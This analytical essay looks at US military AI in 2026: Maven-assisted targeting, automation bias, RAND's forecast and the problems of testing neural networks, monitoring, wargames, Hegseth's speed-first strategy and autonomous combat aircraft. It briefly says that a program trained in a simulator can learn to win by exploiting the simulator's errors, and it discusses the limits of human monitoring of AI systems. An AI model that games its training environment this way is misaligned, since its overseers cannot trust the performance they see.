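Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, thinks this safeguard is weak. Hao relayed her argument on Science Friday. Anthropic's chief executive had said that Claude was not ready to run autonomous weapons but accepted its use in helping people choose targets. Khlaaf replied that a model too unreliable to run weapons is also too unreliable to help choose targets, because people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they are supposed to be checking it, which is known as automation bias.

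The strength of that argument depends on how much time the human has. The geospatial agency's former director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, has said that a team of 20 using Maven outperformed the cell of 2,000 people behind the 2003 invasion, and that the system could handle 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If the 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, they would have 72 seconds for each. An analyst might dismiss an obvious false alarm in that time but could hardly find out who had been using a building for the past year. Khlaaf's conclusion seems too strong for a planner who has a day and independent sources, but persuasive at anything near the pace Whitworth described.

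The worst known error of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, has not settled the argument. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites media reports that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. American officials had said in March that AI was unlikely to have been at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. If old intelligence was the cause, better image recognition might not have saved the school, because the software could have identified the building correctly and still had the wrong record of its use.

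People made targeting errors long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI could speed up those errors if it merely copied existing practice. Lewis cared less about whether a person or a machine made the decision than about whether anyone checked the result afterwards.

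The US military has a poor record of tracking which strikes relied on AI. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that one strike had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part in that strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the officer had described. Without knowing which strikes relied on AI, the military cannot work out how often the AI was wrong.

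Outsiders have the same difficulty. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived and found no evidence that the software had made strikes more accurate. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the comparison cannot show whether Maven caused the rise.

The Army tested the Maven Smart System before the war. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, describes exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps used the system to find, identify and prioritise targets, first in simulations and eventually with live fire. The exercises are good evidence that soldiers could use the system and that it made them faster, but practice targets are a much weaker test of how often it would be right about a country with strong reasons to deceive it. By 9 March 2026, the date of Feinberg's memo, American forces had been using Maven against Iran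 for nine days. In the memo, Feinberg promised that program status would bring rigorous standards for testing the system and clear accountability for its performance.

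## Operational AI: expected after more than ten years

Tarraf and colleagues gave three examples of operational AI. Aegis defends warships against aircraft and missiles, Patriot does a similar job on land, and Skyborg was an Air Force prototype for pilotless aircraft. Aegis and Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, so it seems odd to forecast that most operational AI would take more than ten years.

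The forecast concerned new systems built on recent advances such as deep learning. In *The Digital Battlefield*, an interview from about 2020 with the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence research organisation, Tarraf said AI had been "a part of the digital battlefield for decades" and named Aegis as an example. She saw the new developments as deep learning and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

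Older air-defence systems are easier to check than deep networks. Engineers wrote the rules by which the older systems judge a radar contact, using things like its speed, height and course, so they can read a rule and work out why the system treated something as a threat. A deep network has no such rules to read, only a huge set of numbers adjusted by training. Readable rules don't make the older systems safe, and the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 carried Aegis. Because the two kinds of system differ in this way, the older systems' long service is poor evidence about how soon deep learning will be fit for combat.

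### Games, cars and battlefields

The RAND report expected operational AI to take more than ten years, even though by 2019 deep reinforcement learning had beaten champions at the board game Go and at StarCraft II, a computer game in which players command armies in real time. With this method, a program plays a game, finds out at the end whether it won, and adjusts itself to make winning moves more likely. Its success at these games did not show that a program would soon be able to command troops.

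Tarraf replied that Go has two players who take turns, see the whole board and choose from a fixed set of moves. A battle has none of those features. This answer works well for Go but less well for StarCraft, whose players act at the same time and cannot see everything their opponents do.

One objection applies to both games, which is that a program can replay them any number of times under rules that never change. The RAND report described the training as particularly inefficient and noted that researchers had serious trouble reproducing results. An army can't refight a battle a million times, and although it can build a simulator, a program trained there learns to win in the simulator, including by exploiting the simulator's errors.

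Tarraf also compared battlefield AI with self-driving vehicles on civilian roads. By her account, companies and governments had spent between $16 billion and $80 billion on self-driving vehicles in the 16 years after DARPA's Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, but the technology still worked only in narrow conditions. Her description of civilian vehicles is now dated, since companies have put driverless taxis into service. Her point about military use holds up better, because a vehicle in combat may have no reliable map or satellite positioning, and the enemy will be trying to destroy it.

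Retraining a network far from large computers is even harder for a unit under attack than for a headquarters. Running a trained network takes far less computing power than training one, so a drone can run a network it could not train. But some systems need retraining every few days or even hours to keep performing well, and the unit may have no fresh data to train them on. Engineers could generate artificial data to fill the gap, but Tarraf's team thought it was still unclear whether that would work.

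### Checking a system before it fights

The report's other reason for a long wait was the state of verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E). Verification and validation let designers check that their design is sound. Testing and evaluation let managers check that the system meets its requirements, and give users grounds to trust it. Tarraf and her colleagues judged that VVT&E was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform well and safely, especially where a failure could kill someone.

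Engineers usually verify a safety-critical control system, such as an autopilot, by formal analysis or by simulation. Formal analysis means proving mathematically that the system will never do a specified thing, whatever its input. The report called this elegant but said it typically doesn't scale. Many neural networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and in the worst case a proof has to consider every combination. Fifty units have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, and useful networks have far more units.

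A proof also needs an exact statement of what must never happen, such as an aircraft banking beyond a certain angle. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are school buses, so nobody can prove that a network will never mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Better proof software would help with the number of combinations but would not supply that definition.

Simulation avoids both difficulties because testers can run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose a commander will accept one dangerous failure in 10,000 engagements. At that rate, the system would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 simulated engagements without a dangerous failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers who see 30,000 runs without one can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than the commander's limit.

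That confidence applies only to engagements like the simulated ones. If the simulator leaves out smoke, or a decoy that the enemy invented last month, more runs will not reveal the failures these could cause. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed. The report made the same criticism of formal analysis, since a proof covers only the parts of the world that its mathematics represents.

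With machine learning, engineers also have to check the training data. If every picture of a launcher came from a desert, the network may have learned to recognise sand. Tarraf's team admitted that it was not yet clear what verifying a data set would involve. They also warned against treating AI testing as ordinary software testing, which is only a small part of it and is still an unsolved problem for large programs.

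In the interview, Tarraf compared some deep-learning systems to a wheel that its inventor has tested only on the flat floor of a building kept between 69 and 71 degrees Fahrenheit. A driver would be foolish to put it on a car. Worse, the inventor doesn't know whether temperature and terrain are the only conditions that affect how it works.

### Watching the system instead

Several industry interviewees told the RAND team that a practical alternative was to monitor an AI system while it runs and step in when it goes wrong. Tarraf and colleagues pointed out that this assumes someone can detect the error early enough, its consequences are manageable, and switching the system off is an option.

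A warship under missile attack might fail on all three. A network that mistakes an airliner for a bomber can do so with high confidence, so the screen may show nothing unusual, and the crew may have only moments to decide. Shooting down the airliner can't be undone, and a crew that switches off its air defences during the attack may lose the ship.

Automated systems are easier to monitor in finance than in the military. Tarraf noted in the interview that the designers of automated trading systems are usually present to watch them, adjust them when markets change and, if necessary, take them offline. A platoon using a drone is unlikely to have the drone's designer on hand.

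Monitoring still seems reasonable for some operational AI. The operator of an unarmed reconnaissance drone can often see that it has gone off course, and losing the drone would be acceptable if that were needed to stop it. But monitoring is a poor substitute for prior testing when a weapon acts faster than a person can judge what it is doing.

RAND recommended that every AI project the Pentagon funds set aside money for VVT&E, including any test facilities it critically needs. Because funding is of limited use when nobody knows how to do some of the tests, the report also asked the Pentagon to work with companies and universities to advance the science of testing. Its interviewees agreed that the problem was critical, but they had no solution and could not predict which line of research would produce one.

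### A wargame with robot vehicles

A year after the report, Tarraf and another RAND team tried out operational AI in a tabletop wargame, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020). They adapted a commercial game to represent fighting between American and Russian forces at the level of a company, a unit of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. Players played one baseline game and one game with AI.

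The team wrote new rules for robotic combat vehicles, some remotely operated and others fully autonomous, and for vehicles whose AI gave a better picture of the surroundings. They based the rules partly on the Army's plans, but also included vehicles that could detect, identify and attack targets without a person. When Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) republished the study in a journal, they noted that the Army did not envision such vehicles. The rules also made the machines vulnerable to jamming, among other weaknesses.

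The remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, and opponents could easily exploit them. Players used the robots for armed reconnaissance and often sent them forward as bait to draw out the enemy. Tarraf said in her interview that nobody would do that with a vehicle full of soldiers.

Two games can provide some evidence about how people might behave, but they cannot show which side would win a war. Nor can they show that an autonomous vehicle would work, because the designers wrote its abilities into the rules. Commanders given expendable machines may invent tactics that no engineer planned for, and engineers need to know about those tactics before they decide what to build. The RAND team recommended such games for this purpose because they bring operators and engineers together.

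The game also illustrates a trade-off in remote control, which keeps a person in charge but depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. A military that expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to let the machine operate on its own, which is when VVT&E matters most.

### When speed may be worth the risk

The report's two exceptions to its forecast help to identify where less testing might be acceptable. One is electronic warfare, where a jammer's signals are already data, so engineers can record, alter and replay them much more cheaply than they can stage a tank battle. The other is for uses where having no capability is worse than a failure, which might cover some air defence. If a ship faces more missiles than its crew can track, a program that stops half of those the crew can't track is better than nothing. That reasoning is persuasive when the ship's crew bear the risk of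 failure, but much weaker if the program might also fire at a passing airliner.

The Department of War (2026) made a far more general case for speed in its AI strategy of 9 January. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He told the department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

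Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that mentions test and evaluation. The grammar is ambiguous, so he could have meant obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he saw testing as one of the obstacles.

Hegseth's best argument is that some faults will appear only when troops use a system, because no test range can reproduce an enemy who is trying to win. He wanted troops' feedback within days and updates faster than an enemy could adapt. If a rival fields imperfect drones this year and improves them every month, soldiers whose commanders waited for proof may die because of the delay. RAND's forecast could not account for that risk, because the study had set rivals aside. RAND's researchers also agreed that AI developers need continual feedback from operators.

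The case for caution is that troops can report only the faults they notice. They will notice if a drone crashes, but they may record a strike on the wrong truck as a success. The military has already been unable to tell Airwars whether a particular strike relied on Maven, so it can hardly count on combat to reveal the software's errors. Rapid updates make this worse. If a thorough test takes three months and a new model arrives after two, the testers will have good evidence about a model that the troops no longer use.

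Hegseth's argument suits cheap equipment that fails visibly and harms few people when it does, such as a decoy or a jammer, while RAND's suits weapons that choose what to hit. The 2026 strategy wrongly applies the same approach to blockers across weapons, intelligence and office software. It is also the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), so ordering speed has evidently not been enough to produce it.

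### Combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, based on the same idea as Skyborg, are uncrewed jets meant to take on many of the missions of crewed fighters. The two types are General Atomics' Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's Fury. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* describes an early 2026 test in which software called Sidekick controlled Vengeance for more than four hours. A person on the ground gave the commands, and the software determined how to carry them out. General Atomics reported that it did so "with high accuracy", though the company was describing its own aircraft.

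In late November 2026 Vengeance fired its first missile, over the Mojave Desert. Earlier flights had checked, among other things, that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely, according to an Air Force statement quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. The target was "digital" rather than a real aircraft, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Fury had carried out a similar test in July, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that a further validation event was expected in December.

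These tests show that an uncrewed jet can carry a missile, exchange data with it and release it on command. They offer little evidence that software could find and identify an enemy aircraft in a confused fight, because deciding what to shoot is much harder than following an operator's orders.

The Air Force has moved from prototypes to purchases. On 17 June 2026 it awarded contracts for at least 150 "semi-autonomous" aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. It had not yet chosen the mission software that would direct most of them. It selected three companies to compete for that work and plans to pick the main supplier by summer 2027.

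Use at scale is further off. Stassis (2026) reported in *Vengeance and Fury* that Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said in September 2026 that the service intended to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032, more than 12 years after RAND published its report. Even if the Air Force meets this ambitious goal on time, it will do so within the report's long-term window.

### Drones and the planned command

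Meink also said that by 2032 special operations forces would be able to use thousands of autonomous one-way attack systems, which are drones that destroy themselves when they strike. "Autonomous" could mean that a person marks a vehicle on a screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. It could also mean that the drone searches an area and selects the vehicle itself, which is more demanding. Deep learning can help with both tasks, but only the second requires software that can recognize enemy vehicles. Meink's total doesn't separate the two kinds of drone.

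The Pentagon is trying to bring its scattered drone programs together. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

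The planners want the command to have "service-like authorities", including authority over buying equipment. The JAIC's troubles suggest they are right to ask, since it had to spread AI without power over anyone else's budget. But Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate whatever powers he already has, which might leave the command in much the same position as the JAIC.

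The command's success would not necessarily mean success for operational AI. The command's mission is to build and sustain uncrewed equipment in large numbers, and a person can fly a drone by remote control. The Pentagon could buy a hundred thousand drones without using deep learning in combat.

### Testing in 2026

Progress is less evident in testing than in buying. The Air Force's software contract for its combat aircraft is an encouraging step because it gives companies a reason to care about results. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, operators' feedback and combat performance will help determine the price, and a supplier will receive the full licence fee only if its software provides a useful combat capability. But operators can judge only the situations they have met, so their approval cannot replace a systematic search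 for the conditions in which the software fails.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the 2026 strategy measures success by how fast the Pentagon adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" as well as usage and speed. He did not ask for a measure of how often the systems fail, though.
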